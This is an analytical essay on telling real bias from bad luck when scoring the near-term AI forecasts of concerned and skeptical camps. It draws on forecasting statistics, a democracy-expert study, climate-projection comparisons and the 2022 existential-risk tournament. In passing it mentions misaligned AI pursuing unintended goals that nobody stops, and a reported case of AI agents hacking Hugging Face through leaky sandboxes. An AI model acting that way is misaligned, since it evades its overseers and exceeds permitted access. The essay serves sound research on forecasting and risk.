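# Using resolved near-term predictions to detect bias among AI risk camps

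## What would it mean for a camp to be biased about AI risk?

AI risk here means the possibility that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. People might cause one by misusing AI systems, or the systems might pursue goals that nobody intended and nobody manages to stop. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a worried group and an unworried group gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 250. Each side tends to attribute the gap to the other's bias. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor way to settle the disagreement, but both sides also make predictions about the next year or two, and many of those have now resolved. If one side's predictions repeatedly erred in the same direction, that would be evidence that it is biased.

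### The two camps

The concerned camp consists of people who give a substantial probability, often 10% or more, to an AI catastrophe of this size. One member is Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His estimate was for the next decade, and Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he considers current risks low, so a 2026 without a catastrophe would not count against him.

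The skeptical camp thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Forlini that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity does not worry him "at all" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are more guarded. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that research might resolve this. Catastrophic misalignment is disaster caused by AI acting against the intent of its developers and users. They decline to estimate its probability.

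Skeptics accuse the concerned camp of exaggerating. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places the 10% figure at the end of a series of failed alarms, including a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, accepts that AI already does harm. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy and complains that a decade of such talk has mostly made the companies richer.

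The countercharge is that some people understate the risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this charge in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group accuses the pair of assuming that, when you are uncertain enough, "you should act as if you're certain that it's safe". It compares this reasoning to that of commentators who, in the first days of March 2020, answered extrapolations of the coronavirus's spread by saying that very bad scenarios rarely come true. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's remark, makes a different version of the countercharge. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private.

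These historical comparisons don't settle much. Mueller lists alarms that failed, while the AI Futures Project picks one that came true and dismisses its own counterexample, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Anyone can assemble such examples once the outcomes are known. A better test would use AI forecasters' own predictions, made before they knew the outcomes.

### Why nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts

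Most forecasts of extinction run to dates decades away, and nobody would be left to score one that came true. Survival is also very weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and the decade passes without disaster, someone who said 10% will have given that outcome a probability of 0.9, and someone who said 0.1% will have given it 0.999. Ten years of survival would therefore favor the skeptic over the worrier by a factor of only about 1.11 (0.999/0.9).

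Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters who predict other events well have not thereby shown that their estimates of extinction risk from AI can be trusted. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no comparable set of past cases, so skill at predicting elections may not transfer to it.

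Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a more technical objection, that forecasting scores are poor at detecting overestimates of very small risks. Their example has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that he reports 1% for anything below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better score under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

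Those totals are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. But nobody answers that many, so the objection still holds. It applies only to forecasters who inflate tiny risks, whom ordinary scoring will hardly ever detect. Ordinary scoring can detect a reckless skeptic, because a forecaster who gives a rare event no chance at all can suffer an unlimited penalty if it happens.

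For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting milestones instead, such as results on capability tests or effects on the economy. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends the use of probabilities against their criticism but also values such forecasts. One of the manager's arguments is that probabilities let everyone see who has predicted AI progress well. Critics have also begun to judge Narayanan and Kapoor by their predictions. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* criticizes them for their predictions about how well AI will forecast events and persuade people.

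All of these writers need resolved forecasts, which are predictions with known outcomes, graded under rules set in advance. The rules make grading possible, but sometimes they make the question less relevant. For instance, Metaculus asked whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and its forecasters collectively gave a 96% probability. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but they thought the definition was too watered down to mean much for policy.

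Another risk is that the two camps will make the same near-term predictions. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes a July 2025 workshop where one author from each side spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none, though they "wildly" disagree about the long run. Questions on which the camps agree can still show that both lean the same way, but not that only one does.

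### Leaning, missing and being careful

Directional bias, or a lean, is a tendency to miss in the same direction. Suppose two people each predict ten scores on a test of AI systems. The first misses by 20 points every time, five times too high and five times too low. The second misses by 8 points every time and is always too low. The second person is much more accurate but is the only one with a lean. So a camp's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is biased.

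Alarm is not the same as bias either. A person may sound the alarm at 5% without believing the event likely, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2025) that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable. His 1% describes how much risk to tolerate, not how much he thinks exists, so no outcome could show it to be too high. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. That estimate places her in the concerned camp despite her optimistic tone. Anyone who tries to measure exaggeration by how worried people sound will keep running into cases like this.

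Values affect the skeptical side too. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate AI risk. They say high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on whoever offers them. That may be a sound principle for a legislature, but it would not work as a way to look for bias, because a search for errors in only one direction will miss any in the other.

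Forecasters can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Lohn proposes splitting a probability into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A forecaster with parts of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has weighed a full body of evidence and concluded that catastrophe is unlikely. A forecaster with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing, but will also say "25%" because the first two parts are in the same ratio. A skeptic who takes the second forecaster's 25% as a confident claim, and calls it exaggerated, has misunderstood what the forecaster meant.

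### Four things that people forecast

A camp's bias can differ between kinds of AI forecasts. Some forecasts concern capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. Researchers often measure these with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI systems. Other forecasts concern adoption and revenue, meaning who uses the systems, for how much of their work, and what they pay. Others concern incidents and harm, or the reaction of governments and the public.

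In their Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could outscore the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They doubt that the scores will carry over into real work, so the forecast that sets them apart from their opponents is about adoption. Their calm about catastrophe also rests partly on a forecast about how people will respond. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would meet "immediate shutdown and redesign". They could be right about the technology but too optimistic about the institutions around it. People who worry about AI risk could make the opposite mistake, and Marcus thinks many of them do keep underestimating humanity.

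The camps can agree that an incident happened and still disagree about what kind of event it was. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun does not deny this, but he told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Someone who had predicted such a break-in would deserve credit, but LeCun could acknowledge that without conceding anything about extinction.

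*AI 2027* shows how a forecast can be too high on one subject and too low on another. Published in April 2025, the scenario describes companies automating AI research and racing on to superintelligence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked it against events:

| What the scenario covered | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
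| Overall pace of events | The scenario's own timetable | 70–90% as fast | Too high |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too low |

The first grade is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, and Todd, who chose the second comparison, is not neutral. He argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The scenario also described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median expectation, so some of the first miss was to be expected. Still, a reader who saw only the revenue figure would conclude that the concerned camp underestimates AI, which is the opposite of what the timetable alone would suggest. Todd's own forecasts may show the reverse pattern, with one for a mathematics benchmark far too low and one for revenue perhaps too high.

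### Stand-ins for the camps

Forecasting studies often compare superforecasters with domain experts, and seldom group people by whether they fear a catastrophe. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, while organizers choose the experts for their knowledge of a subject. Readers then treat the experts as the concerned camp and the superforecasters as the skeptics.

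AI experts are typically more worried about extinction than superforecasters, which gives some basis for treating the two groups as the concerned and skeptical camps, but the experts also include many skeptics. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecaster median, while another quarter gave 12% or more. The expert median is also well below the 10% that distinguishes much of the concerned camp. Scoring the experts as one group therefore combines the forecasts of worried and skeptical people.

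Timelines are also a poor proxy for how worried someone is about AI. Someone can expect very powerful AI soon and think that people will handle it, or expect it late and dread it. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of research on the dispute, reports that both sides put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. Even the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a terrible outcome from AI within a thousand years, so their skepticism depends partly on the time horizon of the question.

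Capability skeptics doubt that AI will improve fast. LeCun is one, and he connects this doubt to his doubt that AI will take over. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI replays knowledge that humans have already built up, and that progress comes too gradually for a superhuman system to appear suddenly and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Rapid progress across many fields would weaken his argument more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which relies more on slow adoption and human control. Marcus doubts today's systems but presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, and he worries a good deal about harms short of extinction. A tally of failed predictions by "AI skeptics" would group all of them together.

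The choice of experts matters just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers overrate the technology, because many of them enter the field believing that AI can change the world. They are also suspicious of forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Superforecasters' very low estimates seem to count against this second suspicion, although those estimates could still be too high. Marcus doubts that employees of AI companies know much about the world beyond their technical work. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most and AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An organizer who includes company leaders among the experts will therefore measure a smaller underestimate than one who invites only academics.

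## How is a consistent lean told apart from bad luck?

Anyone who makes enough predictions will get some wrong, and some people will miss in the same direction several times in a row by chance. Showing that a camp is biased therefore requires recording the direction of each miss and estimating how one-sided the misses could be by chance alone. The statistics are simple, but predictions about AI tend to succeed or fail together, so a long list of them can contain much less evidence than it seems to.

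### Why an accuracy score cannot show a lean

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score. For each question, they subtract the forecast from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They square the difference, then average the squares over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Ana gave every event a 30% chance and Ben gave every event a 70% chance. Ana was off by 0.7 on the events that happened and by 0.3 on the others. The squares of those errors, 0.49 and 0.09, average 0.29. Ben's errors were the reverse, so he also scores 0.29. They get the same score even though Ana expected too few events to happen and Ben expected too many.

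The mean signed error, which is the average of outcome minus forecast, distinguishes Ana from Ben. Half the events happened, so Ana's is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 and Ben's is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The lean contributes to their Brier score of 0.29, which is 0.2 squared plus 0.25 for the scatter of the individual misses. But squaring removes the sign, so the Brier score alone doesn't show the direction of the lean.

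The sign of the error is meaningful only if "yes" indicates the same direction on every question. "Will an AI pass this exam by December?" and "Will every AI still fail this exam in December?" are about the same outcome, but a person who underestimates AI will have a positive error on one and a negative error on the other. The scorer must first recode the questions so that "yes" always means more progress, or always means more harm. This takes judgment for some questions, such as whether a strict new AI law will pass, because the law could be a sign of mounting danger or of a society that is handling it.

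A forecaster can have a mean signed error of zero and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that events don't happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If someone gives 90% to ten events, of which seven happen, and 10% to ten others, of which three happen, the errors of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel. This person has no lean but is badly overconfident. On a calibration plot, which sets the stated probabilities against how often the events happened, overconfidence puts the points above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end, while a lean puts them on the same side throughout.

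### How much one-sidedness luck can produce

Ana's +0.2 might still be bad luck. Suppose 30% was the right probability for each of her ten events and the events were independent. Three would happen on average, but the number would vary. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation in the mean, is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10, or about 0.145. Ana's error is only 1.4 times that. Even with the right probabilities, five or more of the ten events would happen about 15% of the time.

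With forty questions and twenty events, her mean signed error would still be +0.2, but the standard error would drop to about 0.07. Luck would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 160 tries. That is fairly strong evidence of bias if she was picked in advance, but weaker evidence if a critic searched the records of a hundred pundits and picked the worst.

### When forty questions are worth three

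Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI benchmarks are not. When a company releases a better model, testers run it on the mathematics, coding and science benchmarks within weeks. An improvement such as more computing power or a new training method tends to raise many of the scores at once. The questions also often close on the same date. If they close at the end of the year, a model released in November can turn a dozen answers to "yes" that would have been "no" had the company waited until January.

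Averaging works because independent strokes of luck partly cancel. A surprise that affects every question does not cancel, however many questions there are. If every pair of questions is correlated at r, then n questions are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, forty questions are worth about three:

| Questions | Correlation between them | Effective number | Standard error at 30% | Size of a 0.2 lean, in standard errors |
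|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.145 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.07 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Even with a correlation of just 0.1 between questions, forty questions are less informative than ten independent ones. Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

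Varying the subjects helps much more. Forty questions, five on each of eight unrelated subjects, would be worth about 18 independent ones if the correlation of 0.3 held only within each subject. An organizer could mix benchmarks with questions about revenue, incidents and legislation. But a camp may lean one way on benchmarks and the other way on revenue, and pooling the subjects would then hide both leans.

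A group of forecasters that fails to foresee one advance in training methods may underestimate forty benchmark scores, but it has made only one mistake. If the same people see how wrong they were, and still forecast too low the next year and then a third time, they have a consistent lean. Repeated rounds of forecasting are therefore better evidence of a lean than a long questionnaire filled in once. The 2022 tournament on existential risk was closer to the long questionnaire. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it gathered 169 people between June and October of that year, and 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, only a handful of them about AI.

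### Forecasts of numbers

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Averaging the raw errors makes little sense when some are in dollars and others in percentage points. The size of a miss also doesn't show how surprised the forecaster should be. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue $27 billion too low, but it gave a single figure without a range, so readers can't tell how unlikely the forecasters thought such a miss was.

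The usual solution is to ask forecasters for a distribution. A forecaster might give a median, a low figure that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The scorer then records where each outcome fell. If the forecasts are sound, about half the outcomes will be above the median, a tenth above the high figure and a tenth below the low one. If the forecasts lean one way, too many outcomes will fall toward one end. Overconfident forecasts have ranges that are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall at both ends, while overly cautious forecasts leave too many in the middle.

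If ten outcomes are independent, a sound forecaster has about a 1% chance of seeing nine or more land above the median, and about a 1% chance of seeing four or more land above the high figure. A forecaster whose medians are always slightly low but whose ranges are wide can fail the first test and pass the second. That lean matters little to anyone who used the whole range.

Detecting a consistent lean requires checking the direction of the errors as well as how often the outcome fell inside the predicted range. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that the observed changes fell inside the 90% range for 96% of the ocean's area. Projections whose misses were all on one side could do equally well, so Camargo also checked direction. The projections of total sea level were too high in some regions and too low in others, but projections of the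 change caused by added water mass tended to be too high.

### Revisions before the outcome is known

A lean can show up before any prediction resolves. If someone gives an event a 20% chance today but expects, on average, to give it 40% next month, they should already say 40%. A rational forecaster's possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely each is, must cancel out. So if a group keeps revising in the same direction, and an observer could have predicted that it would, something is wrong with how the group forecasts.

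Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this principle into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the uncertainty that new information removes. In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and tracks the probability of two heads. The probability starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and the second toss takes it to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

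Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

That finding concerns people who change their minds too much, which is different from leaning. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift toward one outcome. By their measure, a forecaster who moves from 10% to 50% in five-point steps shows too much movement, because uncertainty has grown, while one who moves from 50% to 90% in the same steps shows too little. Combining the two cancels most of the discrepancy, although both forecasters drifted steadily upward. A better test for a lean is to average the revisions with their signs kept and check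 whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Correlation causes the same problem here, since one impressive new model can move the forecasts on every question.

Some runs of drift are innocent:

- **A lucky or unlucky sequence of news.** A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has up to a 20% chance of reaching 50% at some point. One such climb proves little, but if most of a group's 10% forecasts climb to 50%, the group started too low.
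- **A deadline that approaches quietly.** Suppose an incident has a 2% chance of happening each month. The right probability that it happens within a year starts at about 22% and falls by nearly two points after each quiet month. About 78% of the time the year passes without the incident, and a faultless forecaster will have revised downward twelve times in a row. Rare large jumps upward balance the many small declines.
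- **A date that keeps receding.** Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving each year, and never changes that view, will put the median date 13 or 14 years away every year until it arrives. The date slips by a year annually without any error.
- **A change in who answers or what the question means.** If worried members leave a panel, its average will fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

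The receding date matters for AI because people often summarize their views as a single year. In a related result, Augenblick and Rabin prove that when people forecast a number and report only the value they expect, without the probabilities behind it, no sequence of revisions can by itself show irrationality. Some range of possible outcomes would make those revisions ordinary. A drift test works much better on a panel's probability of human-level AI by a fixed year than on its median date.

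Forecasts can also drift in one direction because the forecaster updates too slowly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, concluded from a controlled experiment and data on betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose a striking result should move someone from 20% to 60%, but this person goes to 30%, then 40%, and reaches 60% only after several rounds. The revisions are predictable, so the forecasts were wrong, but the same slowness would have produced a downward drift if the result had been disappointing. Nobody can tell a slow forecaster from one who is biased against rapid progress until the news changes direction.

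The test requires the same people to answer the same question repeatedly, and AI forecasters have only begun to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that answered a question in the summer of 2025 and again about a year later. That gives only one revision per person, which is too few to establish a drift.

### Political scientists and American democracy

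Bright Line Watch, a group formed in 2017 to monitor threats to democracy in the United States, has measured a lean in expert forecasts and now corrects for it. Its surveys of political science faculty at American universities include questions about the probability of specific events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little and Bright Line Watch examined 82 such events from four surveys. They coded 73 as plainly bad for democracy, such as post-election violence that kills more than ten people. At the time of the study, 69 of the 73 had a clear outcome, with an average of 254 expert forecasts each.

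The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. The mean signed error is therefore −0.23, on the side of pessimism. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average probability was 44% and 11% of the events happened. The calibration plot shows the same lean. Events that individual experts gave more than a 90% chance happened 61% of the time, and those given 40–50% happened less than a quarter of the time. Forecasts and outcomes roughly agreed only below 10%, at 5% and 3% respectively. If the experts had simply been overconfident, more events in that last group would have happened than they expected.

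Whether the gap could be luck depends on how correlated the outcomes are. If the 69 events were independent, the standard error would be about 0.06 and the gap nearly four times as large. But with a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry as much information as about nine independent events, and the gap would be 1.4 standard errors. Little relies on the size of the gap and its consistency across the four surveys instead of a formal test, which Little concedes is difficult because the outcomes are almost certainly correlated. For example, some of the October 2024 questions asked whether Trump would attack the vote count or encourage violence during it. His win removed most of the motive for either, so one event probably settled several questions at once.

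It is also unclear whether the experts are pessimists or overestimate the chance of any dramatic event, good or bad, because nearly all the questions concerned bad events. The surveys included only nine neutral questions, too few to analyze. Questions about equally dramatic improvements would have distinguished the two explanations. A test of the concerned camp that used only questions about AI disasters would have the same problem.

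The experts who rated American democracy lowest were also the most pessimistic forecasters, and they did only slightly better than someone who always says 50%. Specialists in American politics did best, though even they overstated the risks by almost 20 percentage points. The two sides of an older dispute about expert bias shared control of the analysis. Little and a colleague had argued that growing pessimism among the people who rate democracies might explain part of democracy's apparent worldwide decline. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), whose authors are mostly members of Bright Line Watch, had discussed that charge and admitted that "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it."

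To correct for the lean, Little fitted a curve relating the experts' past probabilities to how often the events happened, then used the curve to adjust their forecasts. The average squared error, or Brier score, was 0.20 for individual experts. Correcting their forecasts lowered it to 0.14, using the median expert instead lowered it to 0.17, and doing both lowered it to 0.10. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Little appears to have fitted the curve to the same events used to score it.

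The correction curve lowers middling forecasts but leaves very high ones almost unchanged, because only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did. For new forecasts made in November 2024, it lowered the chance that Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the chance that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by the end of June 2025 from 50% to 14%.

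Bright Line Watch has kept using the method. Its *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* reports that the corrected expert forecasts broadly agree with those on Metaculus. This gives the correction some support from outside the original 69 events, though both sets of forecasters could be wrong. The group's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) applies a pessimism correction to the experts' medians and lists them beside forecasts from Metaculus and several AI systems.

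Applying the method to AI would require a stable lean. Political scientists answered broadly similar questions over several years. If AI experts' benchmark forecasts were too low in one year because of a single breakthrough, raising all their later forecasts could make those forecasts less accurate.

### Climate scientists and "least drama"

The argument about alarmism is older in climate science than in AI. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, asked whether the record supported the charge that climate scientists exaggerate. They gathered published comparisons between outcomes and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006.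 Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 report had simulated. Temperature was in the upper part of the projected range. Some projections were too high, such as those for warming in the first IPCC report, but Brysse and colleagues judged that the later reports had been either about right or too low.

Brysse and colleagues' explanation is that scientists err "on the side of least drama". Scientists prize restraint and demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They also suffer more for raising a false alarm than for understating a danger. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said that it would put out no more press releases until it had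 "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case of scientists being attacked for understating a danger.

Brysse and colleagues also describe how leaving something out can make a forecast more cautious. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, new observations had shown that existing models of the ice sheets were unreliable. The IPCC decided not to forecast changes in how fast ice flows into the sea, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 meters of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterward, individual scientists produced estimates as high as two meters. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that it is too early to know whether the published range was too low.

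This is a weaker test for bias than Bright Line Watch's. The comparisons covered a small part of all climate projections, as Brysse and colleagues say, and two of the main comparisons used largely the same data. Melting land ice also raises sea level, so a handful of misses on quantities like these could all come from one mistake about ice.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) gave the main reply in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched the literature for early models that had projected both future temperatures and the causes of warming, rather than relying on whatever comparisons already existed, and added the main projections from IPCC reports. Of the resulting 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, ten were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, four were too warm and three were too cool. They found no systematic error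 in either direction.

Hausfather and colleagues also separated two reasons a climate projection can fail. The modeler may misjudge how fast greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate will change, or miscalculate how much warming will result. A 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues overestimated the warming by about 54%, but much of the error was of the first kind. After adjusting for errors of that kind, Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. AI forecasts can fail in the same two ways. A person may wrongly guess how much companies will spend on computing power, or guess the spending correctly and misjudge what it will buy.

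The reply addresses only part of the original claim, because it covers only surface temperature and the case for least drama rested mostly on sea level and ice. Later checks are mixed. Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues (2022), in *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed...*, found that three more recent generations of models projected slightly less warming than occurred. For sea level, Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's 1996 assessment projected a rise of almost 8 centimeters over thirty years, and the actual rise was 9. But the assessment underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1. Checking only the total would therefore have missed the lean in the ice projections.

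*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) found a lean toward drama in how climate science is summarized and reported. The study used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers emphasized the more severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers went further, though both stayed within the accepted scientific ranges. The study compared texts with each other, not forecasts with outcomes, so it doesn't contradict Brysse and colleagues. Scientists can project too little ice loss while the summary of their work stresses the worst of what they projected. Similarly, a scorer who took AI researchers' forecasts from newspaper interviews could find exaggeration in people whose actual forecasts were too low.

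## What did the 2022 tournament's resolved forecasts show?

The best-known attempt to score AI forecasts by type of forecaster is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress on AI tests, and the superforecasters were further off. But that finding is based on four questions that a single development could have settled, and the tournament did not group participants by how much they feared AI.

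### How the tournament worked

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, while other institute material reverses the two numbers. The groups were about the same size either way, so the error doesn't affect the results. It matters more that many of the experts specialized in something other than AI, such as nuclear weapons or biological threats.

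Participants began by forecasting alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams. Later they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team and let everyone revise again. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay out on the long-run questions, so it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts on those. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

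Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side's arguments had materially moved the other. Discussion within the groups may have had more effect. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation with a skeptical judge. Hadshar found that the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Because the superforecasters' answers converged, many of them would share the same error if they were wrong about AI.

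Taking part was hard work. According to readers' comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply from teammates, who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". At that pace, forecasting all 59 of the tournament's questions would have taken almost 90 hours. Most people skipped some questions, and about 30 superforecasters answered those on when very powerful AI would arrive, so a low forecast on a benchmark might reflect a settled view of AI or an hour's reading by a generalist.

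The institute counts 172 questions, probably because many of the 59 asked about several dates. By mid-2025 it knew the outcomes of 38, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. It chose the questions and did the scoring itself. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, is one of Karger's co-authors, so any bias the organizers had probably didn't favor the experts.

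Participants made their last revisions on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All the AI forecasts therefore come from one moment, just before most people had used a modern language model.

### Four low forecasts about AI

Three of the AI questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked in what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

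| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average of the four probabilities | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Any exact benchmark score would have a tiny probability, so the 9.3% most naturally means the chance superforecasters gave to AI scoring at least as high on MATH as it did. The 2.3% most naturally means the chance they gave to AI winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. The calculations below assume these readings.

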